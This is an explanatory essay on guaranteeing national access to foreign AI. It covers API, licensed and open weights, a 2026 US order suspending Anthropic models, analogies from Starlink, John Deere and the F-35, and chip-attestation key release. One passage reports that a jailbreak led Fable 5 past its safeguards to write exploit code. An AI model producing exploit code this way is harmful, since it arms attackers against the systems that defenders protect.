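# Escrowed model weights and jointly controlled compute as guarantees of access to AI

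## Why promises of AI access are doubted

Escrowed model weights and jointly controlled compute are two proposed ways of keeping a country supplied with artificial intelligence when its supplier would rather stop. Companies in the United States and China build the most capable AI systems, and almost every other country that wants such systems has to get them from one of those two countries. Once hospitals, tax offices or power grid defenders use a foreign system every day, their government has to consider what happens if the supply ends. The supplier can promise to continue, but an access guarantee is meant to hold even if the supplier later wants to break that promise. A neutral custodian might keep a copy of the model and hand it over on agreed conditions (escrow), several governments might each hold part of the key that unlocks the model, or governments might own the data centres together.

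Hardly anyone has tried these designs for AI, so the precedents come from other fields: URENCO, the uranium-enrichment company that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up together; Intelsat, which began as an intergovernmental satellite network; and the International Energy Agency, whose members hold oil stocks in case of a supply shock. How well each precedent applies depends on what an AI supplier can withhold and how. The supplier state is the state with legal power over the model or the chips, and the recipient state is the state that depends on them. A cutoff occurs when a supplier company or state ends the recipient's access.

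### Three ways to have a model

A trained AI model consists of its weights, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes as billions of numbers that allow anyone with enough computing power to run a copy. That computing power, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them, is called compute. Running a trained model to get answers or work from it is called inference, and a country needs both weights and compute to do it.

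The easiest way to use AI is through a model that runs in someone else's data centre. A ministry's software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), or an employee types into a subscription service. The weights never leave the supplier's servers. The developer, the firm that runs the data centre, and any government with legal power over either of them can end this access within hours. The developer can do so by closing an account, blocking a country or withdrawing the model. Anton Leicht, who co-wrote a report for the Foundation for American Innovation on exporting AI to US allies, says that customers can seldom enforce the conditions of such access, because young companies set the terms and keep changing their prices and the models on offer.

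A state can also run a foreign model on machines at home, under licence. Its data then stay in the country, and a broken cable or a blocked account doesn't interrupt access. But the developer still owns the model. It can decline to renew the licence and withhold repairs and new versions, and its government can forbid it to export either. Whether anyone abroad can stop the installed copy from running depends on how the developer and the chip maker designed the system. If the copy must regularly fetch a key from a foreign server, it stops when that server stops responding. Without such a check it keeps running, though perhaps in breach of contract.

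A state can also hold the weights outright, most simply by downloading a model that its developer has published. Nobody can recall that copy, but a foreign government can still refuse to supply the chips and spare parts that keep the machines running, and the developer can stop publishing new models. Leicht judges that open models are usually a generation behind the best closed ones, and doubts that Chinese developers will keep giving theirs away once other countries depend on them. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, rates the Chinese models Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi as comparable in performance to American ones and much cheaper to run. The size of the gap matters less here than the developer's power to decide whether to release the next version.

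### The cutoff of June 2026

Until the summer of 2026 the danger to users of hosted models was mostly hypothetical. On 9 June Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic had already given an earlier Mythos model to organisations in more than 15 countries, including operators of power and water systems (Arab News, *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). In early June, after weeks of negotiation, it also offered access to the European Union.

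At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, and did not specify the security concern. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

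This followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the result as close to a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them. It later reported that every model it tested, including some much weaker than Fable 5, could reproduce the exploit. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, relays a *New York Times* report that some of the officials involved came to regard the document that had caused the alarm as misleading. If so, a mistaken reading of a single report was enough to halt a product that, by Anthropic's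 count, reached hundreds of millions of people.

Commerce did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which let the department send a company an "is informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the usual public consultation. Officials had used such letters to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. According to Rozenshtein, June 2026 was the first time the government enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Rozenshtein doubts that the controls cover such access, because US law has not traditionally treated remote use of American software as an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access for that reason. These doubts did not help customers abroad, because Anthropic obeyed the order the same evening, although it called the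 order wrong.

Anthropic restored access in stages. On 26 June the government let it restore Mythos 5 to a chosen group of more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July with tighter safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic committed to giving US government evaluators expanded access to important new models before release, notifying them of serious jailbreaks, and setting aside staff and compute for joint research. It made no comparable commitment to foreign customers about future supply. The Glasswing partners abroad were still waiting on 30 June, when Anthropic wrote that it was coordinating with the government to expand access to them.

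### What allies asked for

The leaders of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, met at Evian in France three days after the order. At and around the opening dinner, several delegations raised the idea of "trusted partners", who would get American frontier models despite restrictions on foreigners. They spoke mainly with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Diplomats told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said the technology's potential "should be available for all countries", according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). The White House replied that it had an open line to its allies. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reports that the talks were exploratory and the governments reached no agreement.

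The European Union then joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to build a supply chain for AI and critical minerals among allies, in late June. According to Reiners, France had held up the EU's membership until Washington gave informal assurances that members need not copy US export controls on chips and chip-making equipment. Reiners also reports that when Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign, his first request was a guarantee of future access to advanced American chips and models. The administration, which had reassured Europeans about their own exports, did not give him even an informal guarantee that they could keep buying American technology.

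US controls on frontier models seem to have alternately loosened and tightened since the G7 talks. Reiners's claim in October that they had only tightened is too strong, because Commerce lifted the June order two weeks after Evian. In July CNBC reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and agencies could have the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made for themselves. By late September the White House wanted to review new models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them, and it asked developers not to share them with the institute before release, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it had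 reversed that request by 11 October. Britain, one of the closest US allies, therefore lost and regained this access by executive decision within a few weeks.

Washington meanwhile wants allies to buy more American AI. Its American AI Exports Program invites consortia of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications. The sellers receive all the benefits listed in GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026): financing support, preferential export licensing and diplomatic help in closing deals. In August the press obtained a State Department letter that *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes as a warning to 35 partner nations that they cannot belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. A country that complies has fewer suppliers to choose from, so a guarantee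 of access from the remaining supplier becomes more valuable to it.

### A kill switch, or a clumsy safety measure

Many European politicians took the June order as proof that Washington held a "kill switch" over their economies. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, said it refuted everyone who had claimed the US government would never order a general disruption of digital services against Europe. Bruno Retailleau warned that a nation that depends on others for technology can be unplugged overnight, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, from the other end of French politics, spoke of a digital colony of the United States. The reaction outside Europe was similar. After a workshop on 17 June, Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* recorded the kill switch as the main international concern, ahead of the dangerous capabilities that had prompted the order.

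Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, thinks this reading gets the motive wrong. Officials reportedly began by asking Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily for all users, including Americans, which suggests they were not singling out Europe. When the company declined, they needed a legal instrument they could use that day. The emergency-powers statute requires a declared national emergency and a threat with a substantial foreign source; the Defense Production Act is designed to direct production and is poorly suited to a product recall; and no agency can recall AI software as the Food and Drug Administration can recall a drug. That left export control, which applies to foreign persons, so on this view the order distinguished users by nationality because the statute does. Reiners agrees that the order was a knee-jerk response to an alleged jailbreak, and adds that a White House bent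 on coercing its allies has less damaging ways to do so than ordering its most profitable companies to shut down their services.

Christakis and Reiners have the stronger argument about motive, at least for the first fortnight. Their case is weaker for the days after 26 June. Christakis relies heavily on the fact that Americans lost the models too, but from that date more than 100 American organisations had Mythos 5 back while hospitals and utilities abroad did not. Nobody has shown that officials meant to disadvantage allies by restoring service at home first.

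For a recipient state, the milder reading is in one respect more worrying, because a promise about motives does not protect against a cutoff made for some other motive. If Washington had promised in May never to use AI supply as a weapon against friends, then on Christakis's account it would have kept that promise throughout June, and the models would still have become unavailable. Christakis himself concludes that one government could withdraw a capability from the whole world at short notice. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) emphasizes volatility: within a month the EU had negotiated access, been offered it, lost it and presumably got it back, and after the offer the outcome never depended on anything the EU had done.

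### Overcharged, throttled or cut off

An importer of AI faces several risks, of which a cutoff is the worst, and a remedy for one may not work against another. Leicht sorts these risks into three levels.

In the mildest case, the supplier overcharges the importer by raising prices or by dropping the full-strength model from the next year's contract. Leicht compares this to dealing with an inconvenient software vendor. The remedy is competition: data-centre deals that do not tie the buyer to one developer, and surrounding software that works with whichever model the buyer chooses.

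Throttling is harder to deal with. Every answer a model gives uses compute that the owner could put to other uses, so a supplier short of capacity may prefer its own training runs or its domestic customers. It may also hold back supply to raise the price, as an oil cartel would. An importer cannot stockpile AI capability in advance, and it will struggle to prove a breach, since an exporter can always blame a shortage that the contract does not cover. Leicht recommends buying inference from many places, such as the Gulf, Norway and data centres at home, and building some domestic compute, which costs more.

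An exporting state could also cut off access entirely, as Russia did with gas. Leicht regards this as a nuclear option because it would ruin the state's credibility and its companies' business for years. Leicht also thinks no importer can escape the risk entirely, because a country that ran its whole economy on its own models and machines would go broke before the emergency came. To limit the damage, Leicht suggests secure domestic facilities for national-security work and a second-rank developer kept in business somewhere among close allies as a fallback, a role that France's Mistral might play for Europe.

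The June order does not fit this scheme well. It was in effect a cutoff, but it lasted 19 days, affected two models, and did not wreck the American AI industry. Leicht's reassurance depends on cutoffs being ruinous for whoever orders them. A short one evidently is not, and a government that expects to reverse itself in two weeks will not be deterred as it would be from an all-out embargo. Short interruptions, ordered for security reasons and lifted on conditions, seem the more likely danger. Fallback facilities that take months to bring into use would not help against them.

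### What would make a promise credible

Political scientists call this a problem of credible commitment. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a commitment as a pledge to take or not take some future action, and a credible commitment as one that the other side believes the pledger will uphold. In the stricter game-theoretic sense, the other side believes it because keeping the pledge will be the rational choice when the time comes. The paper is about how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A supplier that promises continued access to AI faces a similar problem, because it must persuade others now about a choice it will make later, when it may have strong reasons to break its promise.

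Let *G* be what a supplier expects to gain from a cutoff at the moment it is tempted, and *C* what it would lose by breaking its promise. A supplier that weighs only these two keeps its promise if *C* is greater than *G*. Some measures raise *C* by imposing a loss only on a supplier that reneges, which Patell and Guest call tying hands. A public pledge puts the supplier's reputation at risk, and a contract with a large penalty puts its money at risk. Money spent in advance, which Patell and Guest call a sunk cost, works less well. A supplier that pays for a data centre in the recipient's country has shown that it is keen, but once the money is spent, it has no more reason to keep supplying than before, unless stopping would also mean losing the building.

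They name two difficulties with costs of this kind, and both apply to promises of AI access. First, the gain from breaking the promise may grow, so a penalty that looks crushing when the parties sign may look small in five years if the model is by then worth far more or seems far more dangerous in foreign hands. Second, the pledger may change, because governments lose elections and officials change their minds. Stanford FSI reports that many no longer see the United States as a credible long-term partner, and lists as an open question how to design an assurance that stays credible from one administration to the next. An assurance would also have to withstand even faster reversals, since in 2026 a single administration imposed, loosened and lifted its controls within three weeks.

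The United States of 2026 still needs other countries' cooperation, unlike the state that Patell and Guest imagine. They expect reputation to matter little to a country so powerful that it can do without cooperation. The United States wants critical minerals, customers and partners against China, and allies who feel cheated can take their business elsewhere. Tying hands may therefore work better for a supplier of AI than for the state they imagine. However, Patell and Guest also doubt that voters punish leaders for breaking promises to foreigners when the breach seems to benefit the voters' own country, and a cutoff announced as a security measure will nearly always seem to do so.

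The other family removes the supplier's ability to break its promise and leaves *C* unchanged. Patell and Guest use the term foreclosure guarantee for an action that makes it difficult or impossible for the pledger to do what it promised not to do. They have in mind AI systems that lack certain dangerous capabilities or reliably refuse to use them, and they classify the idea as speculative. Applied to supply, it would mean putting a working copy of the model, and machines able to run it, where the supplier state cannot reach them. If that succeeds, access no longer depends on how large *G* becomes or who wins the next election.

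Such a guarantee has to meet demands that a penalty clause does not. Patell and Guest stress verification, since adversaries are reassured only if they can confirm that the option is gone. A recipient would likewise need to confirm that the copy is complete, that it runs, and that nobody abroad has kept a hidden way to disable it. The guarantee also covers only what the supplier has already delivered. It has a disadvantage for everyone else too, because it removes the power that Commerce used in June 2026 against what it took to be a dangerous fault. Had the fault been as grave as Sacks claimed, many recipients would have wanted somebody to be able to switch the model off.

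Most proposals mix the two approaches, which makes it easy to mistake a higher penalty for a real loss of power. Four questions help to tell them apart.

1. **Who holds the asset?** The asset may be the weights, the key that decrypts them or the chips. In June 2026 Anthropic held the weights, on servers under American law, and its foreign customers held a login.
2. **Who decides?** Somebody has the legal authority to end supply, or to declare that the conditions for releasing an escrowed copy have arisen. In June this was the Commerce Department, which did not have to consult anyone abroad.
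3. **Who can physically stop it?** The answer need not match the legal one. Commerce could issue an order, but Anthropic's own staff had to disable the models. Had working copies stood in data centres in Frankfurt or Singapore, outside the company's control, its compliance would not have silenced them.
4. **Who renews it?** Models age and chips fail. Anthropic alone could train a successor to Fable 5, and it has now promised US officials a look at important new models before general release. A state with its own copy of Fable 5 would have worked on undisturbed through June, and would still have needed both Anthropic and the Commerce Department for the model after that.

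## How suppliers disable technology after delivery

A copy of Fable 5 in a Frankfurt data centre would have kept working through June 2026 only if Anthropic had kept no way of reaching it. Buyers of tractors, satellite terminals and fighter jets face the same problem, because the seller can still stop the equipment or let it decay after they have paid for it and taken possession. Sellers keep this power through four technical methods, which differ in how soon they take effect and what the owner can do about them.

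### Four routes

A seller can disable a machine remotely by sending an off command over a mobile or satellite link. As soon as the command arrives, the machine's software will no longer start. The owner can block it by removing the antenna or never connecting the machine to a network, because the machine keeps working if it receives no command.

An online licence instead requires the machine to receive messages to keep working. Its software holds a permit with an expiry date and fetches a new one from the seller's server before the old one runs out. If a permit lasts *T* days and the machine renews it every *r* days, a seller who stops renewing disables the machine between *T* − *r* and *T* days later. A 30-day permit with daily renewal therefore gives the owner at least 29 days' grace, while a one-hour permit stops the machine almost as quickly as an off command. Disconnecting the machine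 from the network doesn't help, so the owner has to alter the software to skip the check. This may be easy if the check is in an ordinary program and very hard if it is in protected hardware.

Suppliers can set geographic limits on devices that are useless without a service. The operator of a satellite network knows roughly where each terminal is and can refuse to serve it inside a given area or above a given speed. The refusal takes effect at once and happens in the operator's network, so tampering with the terminal achieves little, and the owner's only real remedy is to use another network.

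A seller can also disable a machine without any hidden mechanism, by no longer sending the updates, spare parts and data files it depends on. The machine keeps working but declines over weeks or years, depending on what runs out first. Owners can stockpile parts, strip them from other machines or have substitutes made, but software and data that only the seller knows how to produce are harder to replace.

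### The Melitopol tractors

In March 2022, Russian forces captured the southern Ukrainian city of Melitopol and the stock of Agrotek, a dealership for the American farm-machinery maker John Deere. *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, by Fylyppov and Lister for CNN, reports that troops shipped the equipment more than 700 miles to Chechnya but could not use it because someone had locked it remotely. The German broadcaster DW put the haul at 27 machines, including combine harvesters worth $300,000 each. According to the trade magazine Farm Equipment, the Ukrainians used the machines' GPS receivers to track them as far as the village of Zakhan Yurt.

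The story of the stolen Deere equipment illustrates a remote lock well, but its details are uncertain, and its only source is an unnamed Ukrainian businessman. CNN reported that the thieves could not use any of the equipment, whereas Reichenberger (2022), in *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted*, wrote that the lock disabled only some of it. Farm Equipment reported that the dealership disabled the machines, while an article carried by techyes treats the incident as a demonstration of what Deere can do. The difference matters to a buyer because a power that every dealer holds poses a different risk from one that only head office holds. The businessman also said that the thieves had found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock. The thieves had the machines and plenty of time, which are close to the best conditions for attacking a lock.

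Hardly anyone outside Russia objected to the locking of looted harvesters, but whoever controls such a lock can also decide who counts as a thief. Deere was already in a dispute over its control of machines that farmers had bought honestly. Its software, techyes notes, bars farmers from fixing their own equipment. This kind of repair lock works like dependence on parts and updates, because the tractor runs until something breaks and the farmer must then wait for someone authorised by the maker. The wait does harm slowly for most of the year but very quickly in harvest week. The restriction is in plain view, so farmers who want the means to do their own repairs don't need to prove that a secret switch exists.

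### Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine

Ukraine's army uses Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to communicate and steer drones. It has twice found the service restricted during operations.

The first occasion became public only in July 2025, when Reuters reported it. According to Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*, three people familiar with the matter said that Musk told a senior SpaceX engineer to shut down Starlink coverage near Beryslav, in the Kherson region, as Ukrainian forces advanced there in the autumn of 2022. The engineer reportedly told colleagues, "We have to do this," according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk Killed Starlink Over Ukraine, Hurting a Counteroffensive Against Russia*. Five people told Reuters, in a report reprinted by Daily Asian Age (2025), that Ukrainian officials made panicked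 calls to the Pentagon during the outage and got few explanations.

The Kherson shutdown is separate from the better-known story about Crimea. In his 2023 biography of Musk, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had also ordered coverage turned off in Crimea that September. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on and that he had refused a request to turn it on, and Isaacson accepted the correction. The drone crews had no coverage in either case, but the difference matters to anyone drafting an access guarantee, because a promise never to withdraw a service would have covered the Kherson shutdown but not the refusal over Crimea.

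The second restriction affected Starshield, the military version of the service, which uses the Starlink satellites and whose biggest customer is the Pentagon. Overnight into 14 October 2026, moving terminals began to lose their connections, with no notice to Ukraine's armed forces. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor’*, reports that connections failed at speeds from 72 to 161 km/h, depending on the vehicle and the unit, and that one commander said the cap had halted all his unit's medium-range strikes. Service returned the next day, but only up to about 160 km/h, while Ukraine's interceptor drones have to catch Russian jet-powered drones that fly at about 400 km/h.

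Who gave the order is still in dispute. Musk said that the US government owns and controls Starshield, and that the military and ultimately the president therefore decide on any limit. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the Pentagon had received a message from inside the White House to slow the service (The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, 2026). A senior official replied that the president had never made such a request, but did not say whether anyone else had. The White House also spoke of a "technical malfunction" (h.ua, *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield for Ukraine, sources say*, 2026). A few days later Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, pointed to the terms of service (Carter, *Hegseth points to Starshield 'terms of service' in Ukraine speed cap dispute*, 2026).

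The Ukrainians drove Starshield-connected vehicles into neighbouring EU countries and tested them at speed. The system "worked perfectly" there, according to President Zelensky, quoted in *Zelensky says Starshield still restricted in Ukraine* (Hallas, 2026). A general fault in the terminals or satellites would have appeared on both sides of the border. The result is consistent with a limit set deliberately for Ukraine, though a mistake in the geographic settings could also explain it. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Says Starshield Speed Limit Disrupted Drone Missions* (2026) gives some support to Hegseth's explanation. It reports that Kyiv was discussing either removing the cap or moving to a more expensive package meant for aircraft. The speed limit may therefore be an ordinary feature of a cheaper tariff that nobody had enforced before. That would still not explain why enforcement began overnight,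 without warning, and days after a quarrel between the two governments.

The dispute was over Ukrainian strikes on Russian oil refineries, which President Trump blamed for high energy prices and wanted stopped. According to the same Reuters report, American officials had also privately threatened to stop sharing intelligence about Russian missile launches. Trump said on 14 October that the United States was still sharing it. No official has publicly linked the speed cap to the refinery strikes, but Kyiv almost certainly noticed the timing.

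Ukraine also found no one to appeal to. Four Republican and five Democratic senators asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. That office declined and referred them to the Air Force and the Space Force, according to Meduza's *Pentagon watchdog declines to investigate Starlink outages in Ukraine* (2026). It called the disruption a contractual matter, according to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026). By then the cap seemed to be lifting. On 24 October Ukraine's defence minister announced drone flights at nearly 250 miles an hour, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *Speed of Starshield Satellite Network Is Improving* (2026). But the limits were back by 13 November, as Bellini (2026) reported in *Starshield speed limits return in Ukraine*.

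### The F-35, which may need no switch

About twenty countries have joined in buying the F-35, an American fighter jet made by Lockheed Martin. In early March 2025 the United States abruptly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, and within days newspapers in Belgium, Switzerland, Germany and Britain were asking whether the Pentagon could remotely disable allied F-35s.

The denials came quickly. On 5 March Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, said "We have no indication that this is possible" in a newspaper interview quoted by TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*. Two days later the Swiss defence department went further, saying that outside interference with the electronics could not block the jets and that Switzerland needed nobody's consent to use them in its own defence. On 8 March Lockheed Martin wrote to journalists, referring them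 to both statements. The Pentagon office that runs the programme said on 18 March, "There is no kill switch", which became the title of Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch*.

The manufacturer's argument is somewhat circular, because it relies on customers to vouch for what is inside its own product. Still, TWZ found no evidence of a switch, and no one has produced any since. More usefully, Vansina also said that the aircraft relies on worldwide logistical support, with spare parts circulating between the countries that fly it. A shared pool is cheaper for everyone, but an operator shut out of it has only the parts it already holds.

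The jet also depends on mission data files, which let its sensors tell one radar or missile system from another. American facilities update these files, so Washington decides how and when each ally receives a new version, according to Armed Forces Press (2025), which argues that delay alone would have much of the effect of a kill switch. The article is a weak source for such a large claim, and the damage from a delay would depend on how fast an opponent changes its radars. The United States also controls the core source code, avionics, stealth coatings and engines, according to China Military Online's *Purchases of US-made fighter jets highlight Europe's defense autonomy dilemma* (2026). That outlet has an obvious interest in European doubts about American arms, but Western commentators describe the same dependence.

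Before the alarm, two partner countries had already threatened to leave the F-35 programme, apparently over problems involving the aircraft's logistics software, according to US Defense Department documents cited by Insinna (2019) in *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here's why they didn't*. Both countries stayed in the programme.

### What buyers did next

Portugal and Canada both put their F-35 plans under review in March 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. Leaving the programme is much harder than announcing a review, because it means buying another aircraft, retraining pilots and waiting years for deliveries. Several European air forces were still taking new F-35s into service in September 2026. In Canada, the Starshield affair revived the debate. Kauffmann (2026) cites it in an opinion piece, *Ukraine Just Exposed the Weakness in Canada's F-35 Gamble*, and asks whether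 Sweden's Gripen would leave the country less exposed to Washington.

Governments have spent money on their own satellite networks. The EU approved full deployment of IRIS², its secure communications network, in August 2026, two months before the speed cap. Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe's IRIS² Starlink rival moves to deployment*, reports that the decision added 66 defence satellites, bringing the planned total to 348. Ten Houten (2026), in *Europe builds its own satellite networks to rival Starlink*, judges that European alternatives are gaining ground despite American threats and industrial difficulties. These networks will not help Ukrainian drone crews this winter. Kyiv bargained with SpaceX and the Pentagon over what its contract allows, which was the quickest remedy available but leaves the supplier's power unchanged.

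The case nearest to AI is the Maven Smart System, military AI software that the American company Palantir supplies to NATO under a €480 million deal. *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* (Gray, 2026) reports that Palantir sought to reassure Europeans that Maven has no kill switch a week after the Starshield cap. Louis Mosley, a Palantir executive, said that neither the company nor the US government could turn it off, and called the disruption in Ukraine "extremely concerning". France and Germany have stayed out regardless, and France has built its own system, Arcadia, according to *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (Fox and Lion, 2026). *Palantir versichert Europa* (Seyfferth, 2026) also reports that the German armed forces are doing without Maven. By December, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, was accusing European officials of recklessness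 for turning away from American technology. *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* (Oren, 2026) describes their choice between keeping access to software proven in war and depending less on other countries.

In these cases, buyers left their suppliers when they had an alternative. France could build its own battlefield software, but no European country could produce a substitute for the F-35 in a year or two, so governments reviewed their orders and kept taking deliveries. A government's spending is therefore a poor measure of how worried it is, because a very worried buyer with no alternative spends much like a satisfied one.

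### What the fear follows

The alarm over the F-35 in March 2025 came just after Washington had cut off another country. There had been no technical discovery, and the aircraft had the same software and shared spares as in February. The timing suggests that buyers were reacting to Washington's conduct rather than to kill switches as such. OPB (2025) quotes Margaret Kosal, a former Defense Department official, who thought the unease could be a "canary in the coal mine" for lost confidence in the United States.

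The inability to verify explains more, but it doesn't explain the timing either. European air forces had for years flown jets whose code they did not control, mostly without public alarm. Most likely, a supplier's conduct towards one customer starts the fear, and denials don't end it because customers can't check them. The same thing happened in October 2026, when a restriction on satellite terminals obliged a different company to answer questions about a different product. Mosley may well have been telling the truth about Maven, but a government that had just heard the White House, the Pentagon and SpaceX give three accounts of one speed limit had little reason to take an executive's word for it.

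This reading rests on a handful of episodes, all of which also involved other motives. Canada was in a trade dispute with Washington when it reviewed its jets, and France's defence industry gains whenever a European government buys European equipment. The reading still matters for what an access guarantee must contain. Proof that no switch exists would be useful, and the Ukrainian road test shows that a customer can sometimes establish facts without the supplier's cooperation. But such a test can only find a restriction that is already in force. Ukraine's drones had flown at full speed until the night of 13 October, so no test that summer would have revealed the cap. Proof that no switch exists would also not guarantee the supply of spare parts and mission data, which an F-35 operator needs whether or not there is a switch.

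### The same routes in AI

As with Starshield, the supplier of a hosted model can refuse service from its own machines, and the refusal takes effect within hours, as it did in June 2026. The supplier can also degrade the service quietly, which SpaceX could not easily do to a drone pilot because a dropped satellite link is obvious within seconds. If a tax office's requests are sent to a smaller model under the old name, the office may take weeks to notice unless it regularly gives the model the same test questions and compares the scores. Its only remedy is a second supplier, ideally one under another government.

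Licensed weights that check in with the vendor run under a permit that expires unless renewed. An installed model with a 30-day permit and daily renewal would have outlasted the 19-day June cutoff with ten days to spare, while one with a 24-hour permit would have stopped on the first weekend. A longer permit is therefore worth negotiating hard for, and is probably easier to obtain than the weights themselves. Whether the recipient could get round an expired permit depends on how the weights were delivered. If they are stored on its disks in readable form, competent engineers can load them into other software, in breach of the licence. If the developer delivered them encrypted and releases the key only at each renewal, the engineers have no readable copy to load.

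Chips that need signed firmware are in most respects like the F-35. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a chip, and these chips accept only versions that carry the maker's digital signature. If the maker stops signing new versions, chips already running keep working, but their owner loses security fixes, support for newer software and perhaps the ability to bring replacement parts into service. The harm builds over months or years. But signing also gives the maker a way to cut the owner off quickly, and this possibility is behind the current disputes over hidden controls in AI chips. The maker could issue a new version that repairs a serious flaw and also requires an online licence. The owner would then have to choose between leaving the flaw unrepaired and depending on a licence that someone abroad can decline to renew.

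## Chip makers' keys as a power to revoke access

Chip makers already sell technology for delivering models in encrypted form. NVIDIA, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, publishes a blueprint for installing a proprietary model on a customer's own machines. NVIDIA says the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights and never sees the customer's questions or the model's answers. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, Dell and the AI developer SpaceXAI protect weights this way on customers' premises.

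A state that took delivery on these terms would own the machines and hold a complete copy of the model. But it could not use the copy until a key server had verified the chips' identity and condition, which requires certificates and data from the chip maker. The chip maker would therefore have some control over whether the model runs, even though it neither built nor licensed the model.

### From the factory to the running model

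The method relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that hides code and data from the machine's operator, even an administrator with every password. The recipient's staff can therefore use the model but not copy it. Getting readable weights into the protected area takes six steps, and someone abroad can interfere with most of them.

1. **The maker gives the chip an identity.** At the factory it burns a secret number, the private key, into each chip. It then signs a certificate, which vouches that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. A chain of such signatures leads back to one closely guarded key of the maker's, the root of trust. A maker that refuses to certify new chips prevents the recipient from expanding or replacing its machines, though the old ones still work.

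2. **The developer encrypts the model and sets the rules.** In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the developer signs the software that may run the model, encrypts the weights, and puts the key on a key server together with the rules for releasing it. The server can stand in the customer's own building. A developer that keeps the right to change the rules can later write ones that no machine satisfies.

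3. **The chip reports its state.** The chip computes digital fingerprints of its firmware and settings. A verifier sends it a nonce, a random number used only once, and the chip signs the fingerprints and the nonce together. This signed statement is called an attestation, and the nonce prevents anyone from passing off an old one as new. The step needs no outside help, but a later firmware update from the maker could change how it works.

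4. **The verifier checks the certificates.** It follows the chain of signatures back to the root, looks at the expiry dates, and asks whether the maker has revoked anything. Revocation exists for chips whose private keys an attacker has extracted, but it works just as well on sound chips. The maker can revoke a certificate, let it expire, or close the online service that answers the question.

5. **The verifier compares the fingerprints with approved ones.** The maker signs and publishes the correct fingerprints for each version of its software. If it revokes a version, the owner must switch to one it has not revoked, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*. A maker that revokes the old version and also refuses to supply a new one leaves the owner nothing to switch to.

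6. **The key server releases the key.** The key travels through an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected environment, where the machine decrypts the weights and starts the model. Whoever runs the server can refuse, and a government with power over that operator can order it to.

NVIDIA's own documentation is frank about the purpose: "Attestation is the point where the business agreement becomes enforceable."

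Revoking a certificate does not stop a running model, because its weights are already decrypted in protected memory. The revocation takes effect at the next attestation, which happens at the next restart unless the developer's software requires attestation more often. A recipient might put off restarting for some weeks, until a power failure or a security patch forced it to. A chip with a revoked certificate can also still run any model whose weights are not encrypted.

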